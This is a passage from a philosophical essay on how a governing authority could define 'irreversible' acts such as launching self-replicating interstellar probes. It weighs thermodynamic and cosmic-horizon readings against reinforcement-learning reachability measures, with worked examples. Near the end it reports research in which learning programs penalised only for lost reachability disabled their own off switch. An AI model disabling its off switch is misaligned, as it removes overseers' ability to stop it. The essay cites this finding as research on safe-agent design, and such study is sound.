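Distance supports this. A signal reaches most of the asteroid belt in well under an hour, so officials on Earth could question the operators of a factory there and get an answer the same day. They could also cut off its supplies or send inspectors. A signal to the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive. In addition, before launch people can cut the power, inspect the probe or arrest its builders, whatever the builders intended. After launch, unless they can overtake the probe, they depend on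 whatever receiver, stop order and generation limit the builders included. This dependence is the best reason for treating launch as decisive, and it applies even to a probe that can be recalled for decades.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* calls for a ban on interstellar travel until humanity has worked out how to govern a galaxy. One reader thinks this may not go far enough, recalling the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that the point of no return is a self-sustaining colony on Mars, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth couldn't control its actions. Peppiatt cannot easily dismiss this, since a Mars colony with its own launcher would be an independent colony that can expand further. Still, people on Earth could watch the colonists build the launcher and would probably have years to respond. The example is therefore a good reason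 to monitor Mars but a weak reason to ban settlement there.

### Whether the verdict rests on the stakes

People may object to the fixed-purpose probe mainly because so much is at stake, and if so, we can learn little about irreversibility from the example. *For A Deep Reflection* bases its case for reflection mostly on the size of the decision. It points out that a universe full of barely happy minds might be close to ideal on one leading theory of population ethics and worse than nothing on another. Careful thought would be almost as important even if people could undo the settlement after a million years, because an enormous number of lives would have gone badly by then.

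If the verdict depends on the stakes, the example supports a far more powerful authority, one that can block important acts even when they are reversible. Abolishing factory farming would affect tens of billions of animals a year, but the authority should not prevent it, because a later generation could bring the farms back. Peppiatt's argument avoids this confusion by requiring both irreversibility and a risk of catastrophe, so an act that people could easily undo does not qualify, however large the possible catastrophe.

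A single organisation can launch either Voyager 1 or the fixed-purpose probe, neither needs supplies, and nobody can call either back. If being beyond recall were enough to justify a ban, the authority would have to block both. Almost everybody would allow Voyager, so the objection to the probe must depend on what it does when it arrives. Similarly, if engineers had loaded Voyager with hardy microbes and aimed it at a planet where the microbes could live, it would have been no harder to retrieve, but the launch would belong on Peppiatt's list.

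There are two ways to explain the difference. Perhaps both launches are irreversible, and the authority should also ask whether an act is important enough to block. People who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about which acts to block. Or perhaps only the probe launch is irreversible in the relevant sense, because it takes away choices people would otherwise have had, while Voyager took away almost none. The second explanation keeps the authority's mandate simpler, but it needs a definition that measures the loss of choices without relying on a particular view of which choices matter.

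The comparison cannot show that irreversibility matters, because the stakes alone would explain both verdicts. A test of that must keep the stakes the same and change only the chance of undoing the act. For example, a fixed-purpose probe and a recallable one could leave for the same star with the same goals. Anyone who would block only the fixed-purpose probe must think that being able to stop a probe makes a difference. If someone would block both even when the recall was certain to work, they are objecting to the size of the project.

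## Physical irreversibility: what the laws of nature rule out

Physicists have used the word "irreversible" since the nineteenth century and can apply it without first settling what is valuable. The protecting authority might therefore like to leave the definition to them, but it would have to choose among at least three readings. On the entropy reading, an act is irreversible if it raises the total entropy of everything it affects. On a reading that comes from the physicist Max Planck, an act is irreversible if nobody could, by any means, restore the initial condition without leaving some other change behind. On the causal reading, a launch is irreversible once no signal or craft leaving home could ever reach what people sent away.

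### Rising entropy

Entropy is a property of a body's state that measures, very roughly, how far energy has spread out. When a body at absolute temperature T slowly takes in heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T. Suppose 1,000 joules flow from a body at 400 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to one at 300. The warmer body loses 2.5 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cooler one gains 3.3, so the total rises by 0.8. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a thermally closed system can never fall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* explains, and every real engine increases total entropy.

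Burning a match is also physically irreversible. It gives off about 1,000 joules of heat, which adds about 3.4 joules per kelvin to the entropy of a room at 20°C. A person sitting still gives off as much heat every ten seconds. An authority that used this definition could therefore block anything. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes the same problem in environmental law, where any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way.

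Planck regarded the increase in entropy as a general measure of irreversibility, but the authority would get the wrong ranking if it ordered acts by how much entropy they add and blocked only the largest. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity to build the launcher takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, over three billion times the energy of a 35-tonne probe at half light speed. If even a millionth of that energy ended up as heat, building the launcher would add thousands of times more entropy than one launch, yet building it is the act the authority should probably allow.

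The authority also cannot add up the entropy of everything. Many philosophers and physicists doubt that the universe as a whole has an entropy, and Planck admitted that the concept was undefined. For each act, someone would first have to set the boundary of the system whose entropy is to be counted.

### Planck's test

Planck's *Eight Lectures on Theoretical Physics* (1915), delivered at Columbia University in 1909, defines an irreversible process as one that "in no wise can be made completely reversible". His examples include friction, the conduction of heat and radioactive decay. He also held that whether a process is irreversible depends only on the states before and after it, not on how it got from one to the other.

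The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink makes this more exact in *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. He writes s for the state of the system and Z for the state of its surroundings, so a process takes the pair (s₁, Z₁) to (s₂, Z₂). The process is recoverable if some available process takes (s₂, Z₂) back to (s₁, Z₁). The return may follow any route, but it must also restore the surroundings, including any machinery used along the way.

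Uffink calls this irrecoverability and distinguishes it from two other senses of "irreversibility" in physics. One is time-asymmetry, a property of theories that allow some process but forbid the same process run backwards. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) uses the word in this sense for the tendency of isolated systems to settle into equilibrium. Time-asymmetry is of little use to the authority, because the laws of mechanics allow Voyager 1's flight to run in reverse, but that does nothing to bring the craft home.

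The other sense comes from Rudolf Clausius, who introduced the word "entropy". He called a process reversible if it goes so slowly that the system stays close to equilibrium throughout. Such a process can still be impossible to undo. For example, a charged capacitor discharges as slowly as we like if the resistance is large enough, so the discharge is reversible in Clausius's sense. But the capacitor's stored energy still turns into heat, and the second law forbids the reverse.

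Planck's test sounds close to what the authority wants, since it asks whether people could put things back, but it requires them to do so "completely". Read literally, this would include changes that nobody would want to count against an experiment, such as the Earth turning or an atom on Sirius emitting a photon while it runs. Uffink therefore limits the surroundings to the bodies that interacted with the system. This is sensible, but the test is still far too demanding for spacecraft.

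Planck lists the motion of planets and free fall in empty space as reversible, and Voyager 1's coasting through space is a similarly gentle process. Uffink is less sure that such motion is reversible, because bringing back a coasting particle requires bouncing it off one body and then another, which leaves both with momentum they did not have before. The two changes cancel if the bodies are opposite walls of a rigid box, but Voyager is not in a box. Uffink thinks one could reasonably argue that even the motion of the solar system is irreversible by Planck's standard. The earlier stages of Voyager's journey would be harder to undo than the coasting. The launch rocket burned its fuel and heated the air, and Voyager gained speed by swinging past Jupiter, which slowed the planet very slightly. Complete recovery would require turning the exhaust back into fuel and restoring Jupiter's lost speed.

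A fixed-purpose probe fails the test for the same reasons, so under Planck's reading it belongs in the same class as Voyager. A recallable probe also fails, because obeying an order to stop the day after launch would not restore the energy already spent. The authority therefore could not use this reading to distinguish a probe that obeys orders from one that ignores them.

### What "possible" means

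Whether a launch can be reversed depends largely on what "possible" means. Uffink points out that it can mean that a theory allows something, that the actual world contains the means for it, or that people have the means. Retrieving Voyager 1 is possible in the first sense, because mechanics allows it, and presumably in the second, because the world contains the materials for a fast enough ship. It is not possible in the third, because nobody has built one.

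Planck meant the second, the means that nature contains, including any that nobody has discovered yet. Calling an act irreversible is then a claim about every technology that could ever exist. The second law of thermodynamics supports such a claim in a few cases, but in most others a group that wants to launch can answer that somebody may yet find a way to undo the act. In 1852 the engineer William Rankine raised a similar objection to the idea that the Sun's radiation is lost for good. He argued that mirrors on a huge sphere around the Sun could send the light back after billions of years and reheat the Sun when it had gone cold. Clausius replied that radiation cannot make a body hotter than its source. But, as Uffink observes, Rankine only wanted to return the Sun to its old temperature, so the reply did not answer his objection.

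Physicists mostly avoid the third sense, because it would make a law of nature depend on human skill. James Clerk Maxwell was an exception. He thought energy seems wasted only to beings who can get hold of some forms of it and not others, and that the idea of wasted energy would never occur to a being able to seize each molecule at the right moment. Planck strongly opposed this view, and he may well have been right about the physics. But an authority that is supposed to keep choices open for people has to consider what people can do, because a way to reverse something doesn't help them if they will never be able to use it.

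### Out of causal reach

The causal reading requires less for reversibility than Planck's does. Under this reading, a launch is reversible if anything that leaves home can still reach the probes, even if the burnt fuel and the planets' lost speed are never restored.

The exact condition comes from the expansion of space. Let a(t) be the scale factor, the size of space at time t compared with today. In a short time dt, light covers c dt, which in today's distances is c dt/a(t). The farthest that a signal leaving home at time t₀ can ever get is therefore

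D(t₀) = c ∫ dt/a(t), taken from t₀ to infinity.

*On horizons and the cosmic landscape* states that a universe that expands forever has a cosmic horizon if and only if this integral is finite. If space expanded in proportion to t^(2/3), as it would with only ordinary matter at the critical density, the integral would grow without limit and a signal would eventually reach every galaxy. In the standard model, the expansion approaches an exponential in which lengths double every 12 billion years. For a pure exponential, the integral is 12 billion light years divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 17.3 billion light years. Ord gives this as the long-run distance from which nothing can return. Today's horizon is a little closer, at 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion is not yet fully exponential.

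Suppose a probe will stop at a distance X, in today's measure. A signal from home can reach it as long as D is greater than X. D keeps shrinking, so every distant destination has a deadline, which depends on how far the probe can go and how long people have waited. For the fastest intergalactic probes, the deadline is billions of years away. The launch is therefore not yet irreversible on the day it happens, and the authority would have to block it on the grounds that it will become irreversible later if nobody acts in time.

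Inside the Local Group there is no deadline. Escaping the Milky Way from here takes about 600 kilometres per second, or 0.2% of light speed, and Voyager 1 is far slower. It will stay in the Galaxy for any period of practical concern, though over immense times close encounters throw small stars out of galaxies and could presumably do the same to a dead spacecraft. The causal reading therefore gives the correct result for Voyager, unlike the other two readings.

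The physical definition gives the wrong answer for a fixed-purpose probe that stays in the Milky Way. Such a probe might occupy every star system in the Galaxy and ignore repeated orders, yet always remain within range of contact. One could instead call a launch irreversible once no craft could reach the probe and stop it, but whether a craft could stop it is a military question that the laws of physics do not settle.

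| Case | Expected verdict | Entropy or Planck's reading | Causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Allow | Irreversible | Always within reach |
| Fixed-purpose probe | Block | Irreversible | Within reach inside the Local Group; beyond it, until a deadline |
| Recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Irreversible | Same as the fixed-purpose probe |
| Waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | Irreversible | Same as the fixed-purpose probe |
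| Many groups launching | Block | Irreversible | Same, for each launch alone |
| Building the launcher | Allow | Irreversible | Always within reach |
| Not launching | Allow | Entropy rises anyway | Galaxies pass out of reach, but nobody sent anything |

If the fixed-purpose probe has no built-in limit, its descendants will probably leave the Local Group eventually, and the causal reading will then apply to them. A speed limit at launch would not prevent this, because a self-replicating probe can build a faster launcher when it arrives. Ord also mentions that a slow civilisation could move outward to where the Galaxy's escape speed is lower. Even then, the causal reading would not count the loss of the Milky Way, where everyone lives, as irreversible.

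The physical definition also covers things that nobody would want to ban. Ord points out that if you shine a torch at the night sky, some of the light will reach the edge of the affectable universe. Nothing sent later can overtake that light, so it is out of reach from the moment it leaves, unlike any self-replicating probe. A radio message to another civilisation would be equally impossible to recall, and it might matter a great deal. To distinguish the message from the torch beam, the authority has to consider what each does when it arrives.

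Finally, a mission's outcome can remain open after the mission is out of reach from home. A crew beyond the horizon could still change their minds about everything, although the people they left behind could no longer influence them. A fixed-purpose probe carries nobody who could reconsider, but that follows from its builders' design rather than from the laws of nature.

### Adding a threshold

The obvious fix is to count an act as irreversible only if nobody can undo it and it is big enough. This would exclude the match, the torch and Voyager 1, but the authority would still need to know how to measure size.

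The amount of matter an act ends up affecting is a better measure than launch mass, which would rank Voyager 1, at about 800 kilograms, above the fastest of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, at five kilograms. If the threshold is a planet's worth of matter, the authority has to forbid taking Mercury apart. If it is a star system's worth, the authority can allow the launcher but has to forbid the fixed-purpose probe, as most supporters of the long reflection would want. On Planck's reading, however, it has to forbid the recallable probe too. The authority also has to forecast what a probe's descendants will do, although the definition was attractive partly because it seemed to need no forecasts.

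About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a probe that took over the whole Milky Way would take one part in 20 billion. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, so humanity loses as much by waiting four months. Ord describes this loss as thousands of stars every second, but also as about one part in five billion each year, so that a delay of a million years loses only 0.02%. Ord thinks the proportion matters more for most purposes, since a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in five billion. Someone who cares more about the number of stars could reach the opposite conclusion from the same physics, and might think the authority should be ordering launches.

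On the entropy reading and on Planck's, practically every act is irreversible, so the size threshold alone seems to determine which acts the authority may stop. Without the word "irreversible", the rule would be a ban on big projects and would give the same verdicts.

A threshold's exact number can be a bit arbitrary, as a speed limit of 50 is, because drivers can still check whether they are keeping to it. But the choice of what to count, whether planets, stars or shares of the universe, needs a reason, and that reason will come from somebody's view of what matters. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also partly evaluative. The entropy reading is purely descriptive, but adding a threshold of this kind makes it partly evaluative.

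Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, mentions another way to narrow the term, by reserving it for losses that are distinctive or unique. This does not make the physical definition work either. There is only one Mercury, so the narrower term would apply first to the launcher, while a fixed-purpose probe might use up only a great many ordinary asteroids.

### The case for a physical definition

Even so, the causal reading has advantages. An inspector and the people who want to launch a probe can each calculate the deadline from the probe's speed, destination and departure date, and they can get the same answer even if they disagree completely about ethics. Lawyers and later governments cannot change the horizon by reinterpreting it.

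Planck wanted this kind of agreement from physics. He objected to measuring irreversibility by how much useful work people lose, because the answer depends on where they would have got the work from. In the earlier example, with 1,000 joules passing from 400 kelvin to 300, the lost work is either 250 joules or 333, but the entropy increase is 0.8 joules per kelvin for everybody. He thought physics should be so free of human purposes that even the inhabitants of Mars, if there were any, would recognise the same laws. An authority that has to be acceptable to rival factions for 10,000 years might reasonably start from a similarly independent measure.

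If known physics is right, the horizon is the only boundary here that no future technology could move. A faster ship would shorten the trip to Andromeda, and a better receiver could make a recall more reliable, but neither could get a signal to a galaxy already beyond the horizon. An authority could use this limit to set a simple rule that nothing able to settle other galaxies may leave the Local Group. The Local Group has 55 galaxies, so the rule would cover nearly all of the 20 billion, and inspectors could apply it without judging anyone's intentions.

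New measurements of dark energy, the unknown thing that makes the expansion speed up, could still change the conclusion that there is a horizon. That conclusion depends on w, dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model has w at exactly −1, and Ord reports that the best estimates are within about 10% of that. If w is constant and below −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach. If it is above −1/3, the integral diverges, so there is no horizon and expansion never puts anything permanently out of reach. If it is below −1, space eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, including those in the Local Group. The evidence favours a horizon fairly strongly, but a rule based on one should allow for revision.

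### Permanence without physics

The larger gap does not depend on cosmology. Suppose a single government takes control of the Earth, writes a constitution that nobody may amend, teaches every generation to revere it, and lasts a million years. A signal can travel between any two people under its rule in under a tenth of a second, so nobody is out of causal reach. No law of nature prevents them from repealing the constitution. On Planck's reading, enacting the constitution was irreversible, but so are repealing it and everyday acts such as eating lunch.

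In some of the test cases, too, physics allows the outcome to be reversed, but what other people will do prevents it. The hundred rival groups could all recall their probes from stars in the Milky Way at any time, but none of them wants to go first. If one company owns the only launcher, physics allows everybody else to build another, even if the company would never let them. The authority could not identify these obstacles just from knowing the position and speed of every object in the Galaxy.

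## Reachability: which states can still be brought about

The hundred rival groups could recall their probes without breaking any law of physics, so an authority that wants to protect people's choices has to look at what people can bring about, as the reachability definition does. Most of the exact versions of that definition come from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which software agents learn by trial and reward. Researchers wanted agents to finish tasks without causing damage along the way, but the definitions work just as well for people.

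### States, actions and policies

A state is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough to work out what could happen next and how likely it is. An action is something an agent can do in a state, and it leads to a new state that may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state it might be in. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and a policy is a complete plan for responding to anything the opponent does. Unlike a knight, a pawn can never return to the square it came from.

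For a probe, the agent is whoever could respond to the launch. One policy would be to wait for the probe's first report and send a stop order if the report shows a fault.

### The chance of getting back

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest definition. It uses the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to state s after taking action a there. The action is irreversible if this probability is zero and reversible if it is one.

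This leaves a large gap between reversible and irreversible. Launching a probe whose recall works nine times in ten is neither. The definition of irreversibility is also very strict, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of catching a fixed-purpose probe would stop its launch from counting as irreversible.

Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore also define a graded version, the highest probability of returning within K steps. If recalling the probe takes ten years, the probability is 0.9 if K is ten years and zero if K is nine. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses a similar measure and treats K as a setting for patience, with a small K giving cautious verdicts. The protecting authority would also have to choose K. Physics sets an upper limit, because a return that takes longer than the recall window is no use, but somebody still has to decide how long within that window people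 can be expected to wait.

The probability must also reflect what people know. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a course of action safe if a single return policy gets the agent home with at least some chosen probability whenever it is told to stop. To show why it must be a single policy, they describe a case in which one of two routes certainly leads back, but nobody knows which. If a probe obeys one of two stop codes, the wrong one shuts down its receiver, and the records of which is which have been lost, then one of the codes would work, but people at home have only an even chance of stopping the probe.

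*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a further test, which is whether reversing an action fits a budget. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, there is a way back that might work, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees a return. In the paper's example, a shopping program can undo adding an item to a basket at a cost of one unit. Undoing an order may mean returning the item, searching for it again and putting it back in the basket, which costs 12 units if all goes well. But the item may sell out at the last step, and the program then has to search again. It will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, but there is no limit on what this might cost.

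The recall window limits the time available for attempts to recall a probe. A recall that is certain to work after enough attempts is of little use if the probe arrives before those attempts are finished. By this standard, launching a probe with a 90% chance of recall is only weakly reversible, and an authority that insisted on strong reversibility would have to ban every probe whose recall might fail.

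None of these definitions explains how to find the probability. Sorstkins and colleagues estimate it by letting a program take an action many times and counting how often it gets back before the deadline. That method is unsuitable for a launch whose probes might spread through a galaxy. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, instead save a simulated world, search it for a way back and then restore it. The search can miss a way back but cannot find one that the simulation does not contain, so it errs towards judging actions irreversible. Another option is to label actions, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for declaring how far each action of a software agent can be undone. Probe builders could make similar declarations, though they would have an obvious reason to overstate how far a launch can be undone.

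### Counting the states an act puts out of reach

Return probability ignores how much an act changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that it gives the same score for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the original state can't be recovered in either case. A probe that irretrievably used up one asteroid would score the same as one that used up the Milky Way. They propose measuring the reachability of every state, not only the one the agent left.

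They first define the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount γ is between zero and one, so a state that takes longer to reach counts for less, and an unreachable state counts for nothing. If γ is one, delay doesn't matter and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

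Relative reachability then compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state the world would be in under the course of events chosen for comparison:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The value d is the average drop in reachability across all n states x, with any rise counted as zero. A world with two vases, each whole or broken, has four states. With γ at one, breaking the first vase puts two of them out of reach, so d is 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, so d is 3/4.

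A related measure, attainable utility preservation, counts achievable goals instead of states.

### A model with three states

Take one star system and three states: no probes, a probe in transit, and settled. One step is a year. Launching takes one step and the probe arrives 40 steps later, about as long as a trip to the nearest star at a tenth of light speed. People can try to recall the probe once. The recall takes ten steps, works 90% of the time and brings back the state with no probes. Nobody can undo settlement. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the reachabilities are:

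| From | To no probes | To in transit | To settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probes | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99⁴¹ = 0.662 |
| In transit, with recall | 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.814 | 1 | 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669 |
| In transit, without recall | 0 | 1 | 0.669 |
| Settled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is inaction, so the comparison is always with the first row. Launching makes the other two states slightly easier to reach, and the formula counts these gains as zero. The only loss at launch is the drop in the chance of getting back to no probes. The scores are:

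Launch with recall: [(1 − 0.814) + 0 + 0] / 3 = 0.062

Launch without recall: [(1 − 0) + 0 + 0] / 3 = 0.333

Settlement: [(1 − 0) + (0.99 − 0) + 0] / 3 = 0.663

Lighting the engine of a recallable probe therefore changes the score very little. A recall takes ten steps, so the last useful moment to send it is 30 steps into the flight. If nobody has sent it by then, the score jumps from 0.06 to 0.33, although nothing has happened to the probe. The jump comes earlier if the recall fails, for example because the receiver breaks in the fifth year. Launch causes the jump only if the probe never had a working recall, as with a fixed-purpose probe.

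A broken receiver can go unnoticed for years, so the authority may believe the score is 0.06 when it is 0.33. It could later find out when the loss happened. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) observe in *When to Ask for Help* that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, and every state before a reversible one is also reversible. An investigator can therefore find the year in which a 40-year flight passed the point of no return by repeatedly halving the search period, which takes at most six checks.

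The size of the discount makes little difference here; with no discount, the scores are 0.03, 0.33 and 0.67. It matters much more for states that take longer to reach. At 0.99 per year, a state 1,000 years away has a weight of about 0.00004, and a settled Andromeda, at least 2.5 million years away, has a weight of practically zero. An authority that used this discount could allow a probe to take Andromeda because the loss would barely change the score. A society that plans to reflect for 10,000 years needs a discount much closer to one, such as 0.99993, at which a state 10,000 years away still has a weight of about half.

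### How finely to describe a state

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong 2019) gives the example of a bucket of water kicked into a swimming pool. Nobody will ever gather up the same molecules again, so at that level of detail the act is irreversible. If people only need a bucket of water, they can refill it. But if the bucket held the bathwater of somebody's dead husband, a refill would not replace it. What counts as the same state depends on what people want the water for, which physics does not determine.

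If the authority described states atom by atom, it would be applying Planck's test again, on which almost everything is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues offer a way to relax the standard by giving partial credit for reaching a similar state. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state people can reach and the one they wanted. If a recalled probe leaves a star system whole except for a few comets, δ might be 0.01, and the restored system would count as 99% of the original. That seems about right, but somebody still has to choose the distances, which is the same question Armstrong's bucket raises.

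*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar allowance by sorting a software agent's actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Stopping Barlow's probes after they have used up a few comets would compensate for the launch without reversing it. Launching a fixed-purpose probe would fall into the last group.

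The three-state model is too coarse in a different way. "Settled" covers every possible use of a star system, so the model treats a fixed-purpose probe and a waiting probe alike, although one determines how the system will be used and the other does not. Suppose there are 100 possible uses, and count only the state with no probes and the 100 uses, since nobody wants a probe in transit for its own sake. Before launch, people can reach each use with a reachability of 0.662. A fixed-purpose probe leaves them one use and removes the other 99:

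[1 + 99 × 0.662] / 101 = 0.66

A waiting probe leaves all 100 uses about as reachable as before, if people at home can send it instructions. It removes only the state with no probes, so it scores 1/101, or about 0.01. A recallable probe with a built-in goal scores 0.12, because switching to another use means recalling it successfully and starting again. If we again count all 100 uses as one state, the fixed-purpose and waiting probes both score 0.5.

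Describing states in more detail therefore helps, but it also brings in trivial facts, which the formula weights as heavily as important ones. Suppose a state is a list of yes-or-no facts, each of which people can still make true or false. Any act that permanently fixes one of them puts half of all states out of reach, however unimportant the fact. If the list includes whether Voyager 1 is still near the Earth, launching Voyager scores 0.5, the same as permanently taking over a star system. An act that fixes ten facts scores 0.999, so one that fixes a billion can hardly score higher.

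A measure that adds up losses would avoid part of this problem. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a program to give higher numbers to states that tend to come later, and find that breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. But a sum would still give Voyager and a star system equal weight, because it counts each as one fact.

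As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people care much more about reaching some than others. This would resolve the Voyager case, but whoever sets the weights would largely decide what the authority may block. Each faction could instead name the states it wants to keep reachable, and the authority could protect all of them. That is more neutral, but a faction could then stop almost any act by naming a state that the act would make unreachable.

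### What to compare the act with

The three-state scores use inaction as the baseline, which is what would have happened if nobody had launched. Krakovna and colleagues examine two other baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state before anyone acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the last step only.

In the three-state model, the starting-state and inaction baselines give the same results, because nothing changes unless somebody launches a probe. Their results differ when the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a diner. A program using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can no longer be reached once the diner eats the sushi. An authority using this baseline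 would face a similar situation with galaxies, which pass out of reach whether or not anyone acts.

To see how much this matters, take a galaxy that will pass out of reach in 50 steps, and keep the travel time and discount from before. There are now four states: untouched and within reach, in transit, settled, and untouched but out of reach. From the starting state, their reachabilities are 1, 0.99, 0.662 and 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. After 50 steps of waiting, only the last state is left. After a launch and settlement without recall, only the settled state is left. The scores at that point are:

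| | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | (1 + 0.99 + 0.662) / 4 = 0.66 | 0 |
| Settling the galaxy | (1 + 0.99 + 0.605) / 4 = 0.65 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

With the starting-state baseline, waiting scores slightly worse than settling, so an authority that used this baseline would condemn the long reflection it exists to protect. If states are lists of yes-or-no facts, a single year's wait would score 7/8 with no discount, because three galaxies pass out of reach in a year, even though those three are less than a billionth of the galaxies.

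Waiting scores zero when compared with inaction, because waiting is the baseline. This is the expected verdict for the last test case, but it comes from the choice of baseline rather than any fact about galaxies. By the simplest definition, losing galaxies by waiting is as irreversible as any loss could be. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) defend the same kind of baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that doing nothing may have bad results, but the agent does not cause them, so they are not side effects of its actions. This seems right for an authority that may only block acts, though the measure gives people who want those galaxies settled now no way to express their objection.

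A baseline in which states are lost can also hide the harm that people do. In an example from the 2018 paper, a program drives a car along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as harm by comparison. The same problem arises in a race to launch probes. If a rival would certainly send a fixed-purpose probe to the same star tomorrow, the state with no probes is already lost by default, and launching today scores close to zero in the three-state model. The rival can make the same argument. To prevent this, the authority would need to compare the launches with a baseline in which neither group launches.

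The stepwise baseline gives the same score as the inaction baseline at the moment of launch, but a year later it includes the probe in transit. Letting the probe continue or arrive then scores zero, so this measure never penalizes failing to send the recall. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a program that opens a door to leave a house. The wind will knock over a vase unless the program closes the door, but once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the program isn't penalized for leaving the door open.

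The usual fix is to forecast, when the agent acts, what will follow if the agent does nothing more. The forecast is a weighted average over the future, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ on the state k steps ahead. The first 40 steps, when the probe is in transit, have 0.331 of the total weight. The reachability of the in-transit state therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.331, a drop of 0.659. Without recall, the chance of getting back to no probes drops by 1, and the launch scores (1 + 0.659) / 3 = 0.55. If people can send a recall during the first 30 steps, that chance drops by 0.788, and the launch scores 0.48.

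This method counts the settlement that follows against the launchers, but it rates a recallable probe almost as badly as one that can't be recalled, because the forecast assumes that nobody will send the recall order. The authority would probably do better to use a baseline of plain inaction, starting before the launch. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the same baseline in their 2020 paper because it gives the program a reason to close a door it has opened.

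### What the measure leaves out

The formula replaces every gain with zero, so states that an act makes newly reachable don't count. In the four-state model, launching in time produces a settled galaxy that waiting would have made impossible, but the launch gets no credit for it. This is reasonable for an authority that guards against losses, because credit for new options could let a builder offset the destruction of one galaxy by opening up another.

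But some gains in reachability are worrying. A group that builds the only launcher makes every settled state easier for itself to reach. If nobody else has lost anything yet, a measure that counts only losses gives the launcher a score of zero, unless the description of states includes an intact Mercury. Krakovna and colleagues found a small version of this problem in an environment where a program could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, programs penalised only for losses of reachability disabled the switch, while those penalised for all changes in reachability did not.

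Counting gains as well as losses would raise the score for settlement in the three-state model from 0.66 to 0.78 and hardly change the scores for launch. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, it would also penalise changes that people want. A new medicine or a better telescope makes new states reachable, and an authority that blocked things for that reason would block progress.

### Whose powers count

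Whether a state is reachable depends on who is trying to reach it. If a robot arm pushes a block off a table, the robot may be unable to retrieve it, but a person can pick it up. Shaik and Venkataraman make a small change by placing a tray below the edge, within the robot's reach. The block falls just as often, but the robot can now recover it. A proposal for pricing the risks of software agents, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), uses a strict standard that counts only what the agent can undo alone, within agreed limits on time and cost.

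For the protecting authority, the strict view is a poor guide in both directions. A builder who throws away the stop code cannot recall the probe, but the launch is still recallable if the authority kept a copy. If only the builder has the code, the builder has lost almost nothing and everybody else may have lost a great deal. The waiting probe shows this most clearly. For those who can send it instructions, it scored 0.01. People who cannot have lost the state with no probes and all 100 uses:

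[1 + 100 × 0.662] / 101 = 0.67

For them, a waiting probe is about as bad as a fixed-purpose one. This supports the expected verdict that the authority should decide based on who can send the instructions.

Counting the combined powers of all humanity can make the outlook too hopeful when many groups have launched. Even if all hundred groups agree to recall their probes, and each recall works 90% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If each recall works 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The authority therefore has to assess the launches jointly, against a baseline in which none of the groups launches.

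The table below uses inaction as the baseline, assesses related launches together and describes states by how people could use each star system.

| Case | Expected verdict | Loss of reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Allow | None, unless the description tracks the craft itself |
| Fixed-purpose probe | Block | Large from launch, even inside the Local Group |
| Recallable probe | Allow, if the recall is reliable | Small until the recall fails or expires |
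| Waiting probe | Depends on who can send it instructions | Tiny for those who can, large for everyone else |
| Many groups launching | Block | Large, unless every recall is extremely reliable |
| Building the launcher | Allow | Little beyond Mercury, but the builder's new power goes uncounted |
| Not launching | Allow | None, because waiting is the baseline |

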